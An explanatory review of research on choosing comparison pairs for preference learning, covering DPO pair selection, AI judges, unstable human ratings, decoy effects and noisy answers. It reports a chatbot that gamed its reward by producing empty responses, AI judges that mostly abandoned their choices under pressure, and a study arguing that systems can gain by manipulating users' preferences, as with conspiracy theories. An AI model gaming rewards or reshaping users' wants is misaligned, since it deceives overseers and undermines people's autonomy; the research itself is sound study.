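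A larger difference in quality between the two answers also stops helping after a certain point. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models of different sizes. Results improved until the average difference reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) varied the minimum difference between the two answers' ratings from one point to five. The resulting chatbots won between 36.6% and 39.0% of comparisons with GPT-4o, even though raising the minimum cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815.

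Some differences don't help. Geng and colleagues found that pairing answers from a 72-billion-parameter model with answers from a 32-billion or 14-billion one made the chatbot worse. They suggest that both answers were much better than the chatbot's own, so training it to avoid the rejected one also suppressed good behaviour. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that pairs from two search models of different sizes did not improve a stronger one.

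It isn't always clear what a chatbot learns from a difference in quality. In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), researchers trained a model on pairs of solutions to maths problems, using every combination of right and wrong final answers. Its accuracy was 57.3% when the preferred solution was right and the rejected one was wrong, and 56.6% when the preferred solution was wrong and the rejected one was right, so the correctness of the final answer made little difference to what the model learned. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) looked at pairs in which both answers had the same score. After adjusting for length, whether both were good or both were bad changed the model's win rate by less than one percentage point. This fits the idea that the contrast between the answers matters more than their absolute quality.

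### Easy comparisons reveal little about preferences

The system may learn little from asking about a pair, even if that pair is good for training a chatbot. In the earlier example, K is worth at least 6 and M at most 4, so the Bradley-Terry model gives K at least an 88% chance of winning, and the judge will usually confirm what the system already expected. K's chance of beating L could be anywhere between 5% and 99%, so the judge's answer could change the system's estimates much more.

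Comparing K with M still helps because the chatbot may write answers like M even though the reward model already predicts that K is better. Training on the pair makes such answers less likely.

A developer may not need to pay for a label that the reward model can already predict. *AERO* (2026) describes a system that sends prompts with uncertain comparisons to an expensive judge and labels the rest with its own predictions. For the judge, it picks one answer by Thompson sampling and pairs it with the rival whose result is most uncertain. For its own labels, it picks the pair whose result it predicts most confidently. In both cases it first tries to exclude pairs that are too close for any judge to separate reliably.

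However, a confident prediction can be wrong. A rule that pairs the options with the highest and lowest expected values would show flat A beside flat G. The model values G at 0, but G allows pets, so a person with a dog would pick it. Showing an option because it looks bad can therefore expose an error in a confident prediction, but only if the system can learn from the unexpected choice.

### Random pairs in online training

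Oh and colleagues studied online DPO, in which the chatbot keeps writing new answers as it learns. They trained four language models, with 1.7 billion to 7 billion parameters, to be harmless, to be helpful or to follow general instructions. They compared choosing pairs at random with active preference learning, which chooses them in two steps.

The first step keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, which are those the chatbot might answer in many different ways. The second picks the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, a score that DPO derives from how training has changed the chatbot:

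implicit reward = β × log(current probability of the answer / original probability)

If training has doubled one answer's probability and halved another's, the difference between their implicit rewards is about 1.39β.

Neither step measures reward uncertainty. A request for a poem has high entropy because many poems are possible, even if the system can easily predict which ones people would like. A large difference in implicit reward shows that the chatbot has learned to favour one answer, but not how reliable that preference is. Before training, all the implicit rewards are 0, so the second step can't distinguish between pairs.

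The experiment therefore doesn't test exploration based on disagreement between models, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one active method. *CoAct* (2026) describes a version of active preference learning whose second step does the opposite, picking the pairs the model is least certain about. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) lists several other methods, including one that uses Fisher information and one that combines reward uncertainty with varied prompts.

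Oh and colleagues measured the win rate, which is how often a judge preferred the chatbot's answers after DPO to its answers before. They ran 27 combinations of task, language model and judge, most of them three times. The table shows the number of combinations in which each method had the higher average win rate.

| Judge | Random selection ahead | Active selection ahead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 models | 6 | 0 |
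| DeBERTa, a small reward model | 7 | 2 |
| Skywork, a stronger reward model | 4 | 5 |
| Beaver, a reward model for safety | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 17 | 10 |

Many of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so the totals don't prove that random selection is better. The clearest results come from the largest chatbot, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-5 as the judge. Random selection gave a win rate of 54.7% against the original chatbot, compared with 49.0% for active selection, which means the judge liked the actively trained chatbot about as much as the original.

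Active selection was also much slower, taking 181 seconds per cycle of choosing pairs and updating the chatbot, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. This matters most when an AI judge supplies cheap labels. If medical experts supply them, the three extra minutes of computing may cost far less than the labels, but they would still be wasted if the chosen pairs were no better than random ones.

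### When active selection prevented a collapse

Oh and colleagues also gave each chatbot seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, to check whether training had damaged its general abilities. In the harmlessness task, active selection protected Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, from severe damage. The table shows the average change in accuracy and, after the ± sign, the standard deviation across runs.

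| Judge | Random selection (percentage points) | Active selection (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver | −9.55 ± 15.90 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |
| DeBERTa | −12.35 ± 14.08 | −0.39 ± 0.84 |

The random runs had very different results, as the large standard deviations show. With Beaver as the judge, the figures would fit one run that lost nearly 30 points and two that hardly changed. With so few runs, the true risk of a collapse could be much higher or lower.

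In one run with Gemma-2B and Beaver, the chatbot's win rate had risen from 50% to more than 70% by step 500, even though its answers had shrunk from an average of 206 characters to empty responses on all 16 test prompts. This is an extreme case of reward overoptimization, since the judge apparently treated saying nothing as harmless.

Active selection did not prevent every collapse. When Llama-3.2-3B learned to follow general instructions with DeBERTa as the judge, active selection reduced its accuracy by an average of 9.4 points, while random selection raised it by 1.1. With Skywork as the judge for the same task, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B lost an average of more than 9 points under both methods. The evidence suggests that active selection can stabilize some fragile runs, but that developers can't rely on it to prevent collapse.

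### Why the two studies disagree

Nobody appears to have published a replication of either study, so the best evidence about why they disagree comes from the differences between them.

| | *ActiveUltraFeedback* | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers | From 30 models, written in advance | From the chatbot in training, new at each step |
| Chatbot | 8 billion parameters, trained after collecting the pairs | 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, trained while collecting them |
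| Best active rules, or the one tested | Large difference in quality, predicted by an ensemble | High entropy, then a large difference in implicit reward |
| Judge | Qwen 3 235B | Three reward models and three GPT-5 models |
| Measure of success | Four benchmarks, and a separate test of reward models | Win rate, with seven benchmarks to check for damage |
| Random baseline | Two of the 30 models' answers | Two of the chatbot's own answers |

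The source of the answers is probably the most important difference. When ActiveUltraFeedback restricted DRTS to the 15 largest models, the chatbot's gain fell from 11.2 points to 1.7. With the five largest and five smallest, it was 9.0. A rule that selects pairs with a large difference in quality needs some bad answers. A single chatbot's answers to one prompt are likely to be more alike than those of 30 models, so fewer pairs will have a large difference. The 15 largest models may also have done badly because both answers were too far above the chatbot's own level, as in Geng and colleagues' failed pairings.

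But a narrower range of answers can't fully explain Oh and colleagues' result. The 2026 Google DeepMind study also used answers from the chatbot being trained, and choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement still beat random selection. Oh and colleagues' result could therefore be partly due to the lack of any measure of reward uncertainty.

The training method matters too. The Google DeepMind researchers used the labels to train a reward model, while DPO trains the chatbot directly on each pair. An uncertain pair can correct a reward model but be a poor example for training a chatbot directly, which would explain why InfoMax did as well as random selection for reward models but worse than random selection for chatbots trained with DPO.

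The other differences seem less important. An increase from 7 billion to 8 billion parameters is too small to explain much. Random selection did best with the GPT-5 judges, which are the most similar to ActiveUltraFeedback's judge, so the judge doesn't explain why choosing pairs worked in that study. The two studies also measured success differently, but DRTS had its largest advantage on AlpacaEval 2, which is itself a kind of win rate. Oh and colleagues' benchmarks mostly detect lost knowledge, so they would probably miss many of the improvements ActiveUltraFeedback measured.

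Although their main results differ, both studies found that some active rules did worse than random selection with DPO. Random selection takes almost no computation, covers many kinds of answer and doesn't depend on a model's predictions being right. A system can also learn a lot from an ordinary question if it uses the answer well. Bose and colleagues, who studied how to personalize an AI assistant, found that the choice of question mattered far less than what the system inferred from the answer about preferences it hadn't asked about.

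### The dependence on AI judges

Both studies used AI judges for the labels, which may have made large differences look more useful than they would be with people. ActiveUltraFeedback's judge scored each answer separately, and the system treated the higher-scoring one as preferred. A person would have to read both answers and choose. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparisons between very different items can produce unreliable answers. People may find it easy to choose between a good and a bad explanation of the same idea, but harder to choose between an explanation and a joke.

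The judge's scores agreed with human preferences 62.7% of the time on one benchmark. But labels from a more accurate judge don't necessarily produce a better chatbot. ActiveUltraFeedback also tested a Skywork reward model that scored 83.9 on RewardBench 2, compared with 74.4 for the chosen judge. In early experiments, the Skywork model's labels produced much worse chatbots.

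## How far people's answers can correct the model

AI judges can stand in for people in an experiment, but they can't show how reliably people's own answers would correct a model. A comparison corrects a preference model only if four things are true:

1. The person prefers one of the options.
2. They can tell which one they prefer.
3. They report it.
4. The system interprets the answer correctly.

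All four hold when a type 2 person picks flat C over flat A and the system rules out type 1. If one fails, the system still changes its model after the answer, but the change may make the model worse.

### Preferences that form during the question

People sometimes answer a question without having a preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in two datasets of scores out of 100. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms, they rated how harmful a request to a chatbot was. Two similar items rated by the same person counted as an inconsistent pair if their scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent. One person rated the same exchange, a greeting and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

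The figure for PluriHarms was 36%, but some of those requests differed in meaning, so people had good reason to rate them differently. Among requests that meant the same thing, 17% of rating pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish two causes. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view but replies because the task requires it. A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, someone gave a score of 87 to a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model and later gave the same answer 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference still contains some information about what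 the person cares about.

In PluriHarms, these inconsistencies didn't cancel out over many people. The less consistent half of the raters scored requests as 13 points less harmful on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Part of this could come from the scale, since someone who rates most requests near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows whether leaving these raters out would produce a better reward model.

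Both datasets contain ratings, and the researchers accept that comparing two specific answers can be easier, especially when one is clearly better. An unstable preference can also be a weak one, so if someone picks the same answer in 75% of contexts, the Bradley-Terry model can represent that as a small difference in score. The alternatives to choices may also be worse. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) reports an experiment in which people's choices conveyed their preferences to an AI system better than the instructions they wrote for it. Two choices were enough to match the predictive value of a written prompt.

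### What else is on the screen

A person who has a preference may still choose differently when the system adds a third option. *Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment by Simonson and Tversky in which one group chose between six dollars and a nice pen, and 36% took the pen. A second group could also choose a plainer pen. Only 2% took it, but the share who took the nice pen rose to 46%. The plainer pen was a decoy, an option that few people want but makes a similar, better one more attractive.

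The Bradley-Terry model, extended to three options, doesn't allow for this. It predicts that the nice pen's share would have fallen slightly, to about 35%. On the model's scale, the decoy raised the nice pen's score by about 0.45 relative to the money.

In the flats example, B could act as a decoy for A, because every type values B one point less than A. If B had the same effect as the plain pen, a type 2 person, who prefers C to A by six points, would still almost always pick C. A type 3 person prefers C by only one point, and their chance of choosing C over A would fall from 73% to 63%. Decoys therefore distort close comparisons most. A list of the best matches often contains several similar options, so it may include decoys by accident.

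*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) offers one explanation. When people find two options hard to compare, they rely on easier comparisons. For example, it is hard to weigh a pen against money, but easy to see that one pen is nicer than another.

Researchers disagree about how large the attraction effect usually is. *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* describes more than 30 years of positive results, but also recent doubts about the effect in consumer choices. In *Attraction to similar options*, 38 people chose the decoy-favoured option 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Individual rates ranged from 38% to 68%, and a few people reliably chose the other option. But *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* found the effect in shoppers' actual wine purchases.

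A system can avoid on-screen decoys by showing only two options, or it can model their effects. *DeepHalo* (2026) gives each option a base score, then adds an effect for each other option on the screen and for combinations of them. The nice pen's score would rise by 0.45 whenever the plain pen was present. But the system needs data from many different sets of options to learn these effects.

People also tend to leave things as they are (the status-quo effect) and, in a closely related tendency, to hold on to what they already own (the endowment effect). The economist Jack Knetsch demonstrated the endowment effect in 1989 by giving some people a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offering each person a swap. Of those who started with the mug, 89% kept it, and of those who started with the chocolate, 90% kept it. When a third group chose freely, 56% took the mug. Such tendencies could cause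 errors in a system such as McGinty and Smyth's, which keeps the person's last choice on the screen and treats a repeat choice as a sign that none of the new options is better. The effect may be weaker there, since the person has only clicked on the product and doesn't own it.

### Labelling the recommendation

These experiments didn't test a "recommended" label, but they give reason to expect that one would affect the choice. Someone who knows little about flats may also sensibly take the label as advice and pick A. The system would then count its own recommendation as new evidence that the person likes A.

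If the system always labels its current best option, people's choices don't show how much of that option's success comes from the label. The system could measure this by putting the label on A for a random half of its users and on C for the other half. If A won 60% of the time with the label and 40% when C had it, the two flats would be equally popular without the label, and the label would add about 0.41 points. But this test gives some people misleading advice. A simpler precaution is to put the options in random order and reveal the recommendation only after the person has chosen.

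### Questions that people can answer

The comparison a model is least sure about may be one that the person can't answer either. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, give the example of a household robot that needs to know how fast to move its arm. If the robot considers every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely to be the preferred one, and tries to halve the possibilities with each question, it will ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, a difference nobody could see.

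Comparing 4.9 with 5.1 metres per second and comparing 2 with 8 both divide the possible preferred speeds at 5. Suppose a person prefers 3 metres per second, and each metre per second away from that lowers the score by one point. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they would choose 4.9 over 5.1 only 55% of the time, but 2 over 8 about 98% of the time. The robot is equally unsure of both answers beforehand, but it learns far more from the second comparison.

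The halving rule in this example is volume removal, the method that Sadigh and colleagues used for simulated cars. Bıyık and colleagues replaced it with the maximum-information rule, which subtracts the person's own uncertainty about the answer. They also tested an "About Equal" button. Their formula for it uses a threshold δ, the smallest difference that people notice:

P(about equal) = (e^(2δ) − 1) × P(picks first) × P(picks second)

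When δ is 1, people press the button 46% of the time if the options have equal scores, and 4% of the time if the scores differ by 4 points. In simulations, the button reduced wrong answers. The maximum-information rule learned faster than volume removal both with and without the button.

They then tested both rules on people. Fifteen judged a simulated car and a simulated robot that tossed objects into baskets, and another 12 judged a real robot arm reaching around obstacles. Each person answered 30 questions per task, half from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced them. Participants rated questions from the maximum-information rule as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, volume removal also produced significantly more pairs that people said they couldn't tell apart.

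At the end of the simulated tasks, people compared the behaviour the system had learned from each set of answers. They significantly preferred the behaviour learned with the maximum-information rule, so the easier questions also led to better results. But the study had no group with random questions, and in the simulations random questions produced only slightly more wrong answers than the maximum-information rule. The researchers also asked people to rank the relevant features beforehand so that they would answer more consistently. This may have helped people form preferences they wouldn't otherwise have had.

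Even easy questions take time, so Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's expected information. They prove that the system should stop asking when the result is negative for every remaining question.

### Whether people stand by their answers

People may not remember or defend a choice they have just made. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot answers and then explain why. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. People reported only 9% of these 200 swaps. One participant chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, then praised the accuracy of the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

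This doesn't mean that 91% of the labels were wrong, because the swap came after the choice and an ordinary labelling project would have recorded the original click. Some people may also have noticed and said nothing, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. The result is more of a problem for systems that ask for reasons. Asking someone why they picked flat G could reveal that they have a dog, but Wu's participants gave fluent reasons for choices they had never made.

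Wu also trained reward models on deliberately reversed labels. Reversing 10% of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so developers might not notice such errors. Which labels he reversed mattered more. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs changed the smaller model's preference in 40% of cases, compared with 23% for the clearest 30%. This suggests a risk for methods that seek out close pairs, but the experiment overstates it. Wu reversed every label in the group, whereas people who can't tell two answers apart should still pick the better one about half the time.

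### Doubt that more answers can't remove

A system can learn what a group of people prefers by collecting more answers, but this won't make the group agree. Suppose 60% of a pool of labellers are type 2 and 40% are type 3. When they compare C with D, about 60% will choose C, however many labels the developer buys. A single Bradley-Terry model would represent this as a difference of about 0.4 points in favour of C. Nobody in the pool has that mild preference, since type 2 people prefer C by 8 points and type 3 people prefer D by 7.

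The remedy depends on why people disagree. If they value different things, the system could learn separate models for different groups. But they may also understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one labeller and emotionally supportive to another. Each may answer consistently, so repeating the question won't reveal the problem, though clearer instructions might.

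If labellers differ mainly in skill, the system can choose whom to ask. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) give each labeller a cost and a reliability β, which multiplies the difference between two answers' scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. Their system decides both when to ask a question and whom to ask. Suppose an expert has a β of 2 and a novice a β of 0.5. When two answers differ by one point, the expert picks the better one 88% of the time and the novice 62%. When they differ by eight points, even the novice is right 98% of the time, so paying for the expert would be wasteful.

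This framework assumes that all labellers share the same underlying values. If they don't, choosing whom to ask also means choosing whose preferences count. A system that favoured type 3 people because they answered more consistently would learn to recommend D to everyone.

### Sending hard comparisons to a stronger judge

A developer can also send difficult comparisons to a more capable AI model. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, combined a fast reward model, trained on about 7,000 pairs, with DeepSeek-R1, a slower model that reasons before it answers. The reward model measures how far each new pair is from its training examples, and the system sends unfamiliar pairs to DeepSeek-R1. For familiar pairs, it uses the reward model's prediction, even if that is close to 50%. The researchers reason that a stronger judge can make up for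 a lack of training data but can't settle a question on which people disagree.

They tested this on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with known answers. The table compares sending the judge the most uncertain pairs with sending it the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

| Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
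| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% |

Sending the judge 9% of the pairs, chosen by uncertainty, worked as well as sending it 42% chosen at random. The benefit for chatbots trained with this feedback was smaller. On Arena-Hard, a test with difficult prompts, the win rate was 28.1% without the judge, 28.5% when it received about 18% of pairs at random, and 29.8% when a similar share was chosen by uncertainty. Differences this small could be due to chance.

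The judge's answers guide the chatbot's training but don't update the reward model, so this is not full active learning. Xu and colleagues suggest updating the reward model too, or sending the uncertain pairs to people instead of an AI judge. AI judges also have weaknesses. When Wu pressured 13 AI models to abandon their choices, the median model did so 91% of the time.

### Allowing for wrong answers

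The system can also avoid relying too heavily on any one answer. In *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024) describe a system that counts how many of a person's answers each possible set of preferences contradicts, then keeps the sets whose count is within k of the lowest. This method doesn't calculate probabilities.

Suppose a type 3 person mistakenly picks B over D, then picks D over A and D over C. Type 3 contradicts only the first answer, while types 1 and 2 each contradict the last two answers. If k is 0, only type 3 remains, and the system recommends D. If k is 1, all three types remain, and the system asks another question. A larger k protects against more mistakes but requires more questions.

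This works because a person's answers contradict wrong models more often than the right one. If the person makes mistakes 10% of the time, and a wrong model disagrees with the right one on ten questions, the answers will contradict the wrong model eight more times on average. But Escamocher and colleagues assume that mistakes are independent and equally likely on every question. A decoy or label that pushes many answers in the same direction breaks this assumption, and more questions of the same kind would then strengthen the error.

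*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) limits the size of the errors instead. The researchers wanted to help a homelessness agency in Los Angeles choose a policy for allocating scarce housing, where a bad recommendation could do serious harm. Their system looks for questions and recommendations that work well in the worst case, including when answers are inconsistent.

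The flats example shows how such a limit could change a recommendation. Suppose someone picks D over B, and the system allows errors of up to one point. Type 2 people value B only one point above D, so the person could still be type 2. The system can rule out type 1, for whom that choice would be a 9-point error. C now has the smallest worst-case regret, at 7 points, so the system recommends C. If it had allowed no errors, it would have recommended D.

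Another approach is to train people to answer the way the system expects. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that training, interface design and the wording of the question could all bring people's answers closer to the assumed model. This can make the answers easier to interpret, but it also shows how much the questioner can influence them.

### When the system changes what people want

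A system that chooses what people see may change their preferences as well as learn them. Suppose a type 2 person sees only flats like A for months and comes to value A at 9 instead of 4. Taking A loses 6 points by their original preferences but only 1 by their new ones. The system's predictions have become more accurate partly because the person's preferences have changed to match them.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) argues that ordinary training can reward an AI system for changing a person's preferences. In its example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He dislikes the first one, so the system loses 100 points, but seeing it turns him into a believer, and the system gains 100 points for each one after that. After three rounds it has a net gain of 100 points. A system that maximizes Bob's satisfaction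 over three or more rounds will therefore choose to change him, although he would have objected at the start.

They considered eight possible goals for a system whose users' preferences can change, and found a problem with each.

| What the system tries to achieve | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Satisfy the person's preferences at each moment | It can gain by making those preferences easier to satisfy |
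| Satisfy the preferences they have at the end | It ignores any earlier objections |
| Satisfy the preferences they had at the start | It can hold them to wishes they would have outgrown |
| Satisfy the preferences they would have had without the system | It can't help them improve on those preferences |
| Satisfy current preferences without changing how they develop | It may be able to do very little |
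| Satisfy only the next moment's preferences | It may still use tricks that work quickly, such as clickbait |
| Satisfy one set of preferences that the designers consider correct | The designers have to decide what people should want |
| Do only what every possible version of the person would prefer to having no system | It may have to do nothing |

One reply is that the danger depends on how the system chooses. The system in the flats example treats each person's type as fixed, so it can't plan to change it, though it could still do so by accident. A system that learns by trial and error to get its recommendations accepted could find that influencing people's preferences helps, even without an explicit model of how preferences change.

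Another reply is that influence can be good for people. Teachers and therapists change what people want, often because those people ask them to, and the FlatFinder suggestions helped students notice preferences they hadn't stated. Showing varied options also makes people less likely to settle for A because they have seen nothing else. But the system still influences people, because it decides which alternatives they see. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that we can't tell from expressed satisfaction alone whether a system respects people's choices or has shaped what they want.

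Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single goal can solve the problem, but they don't conclude that AI systems should avoid all influence on people. People help each other in acceptable ways without a complete theory of whose preferences should count when someone changes, and the researchers are cautiously optimistic that AI systems could do the same.
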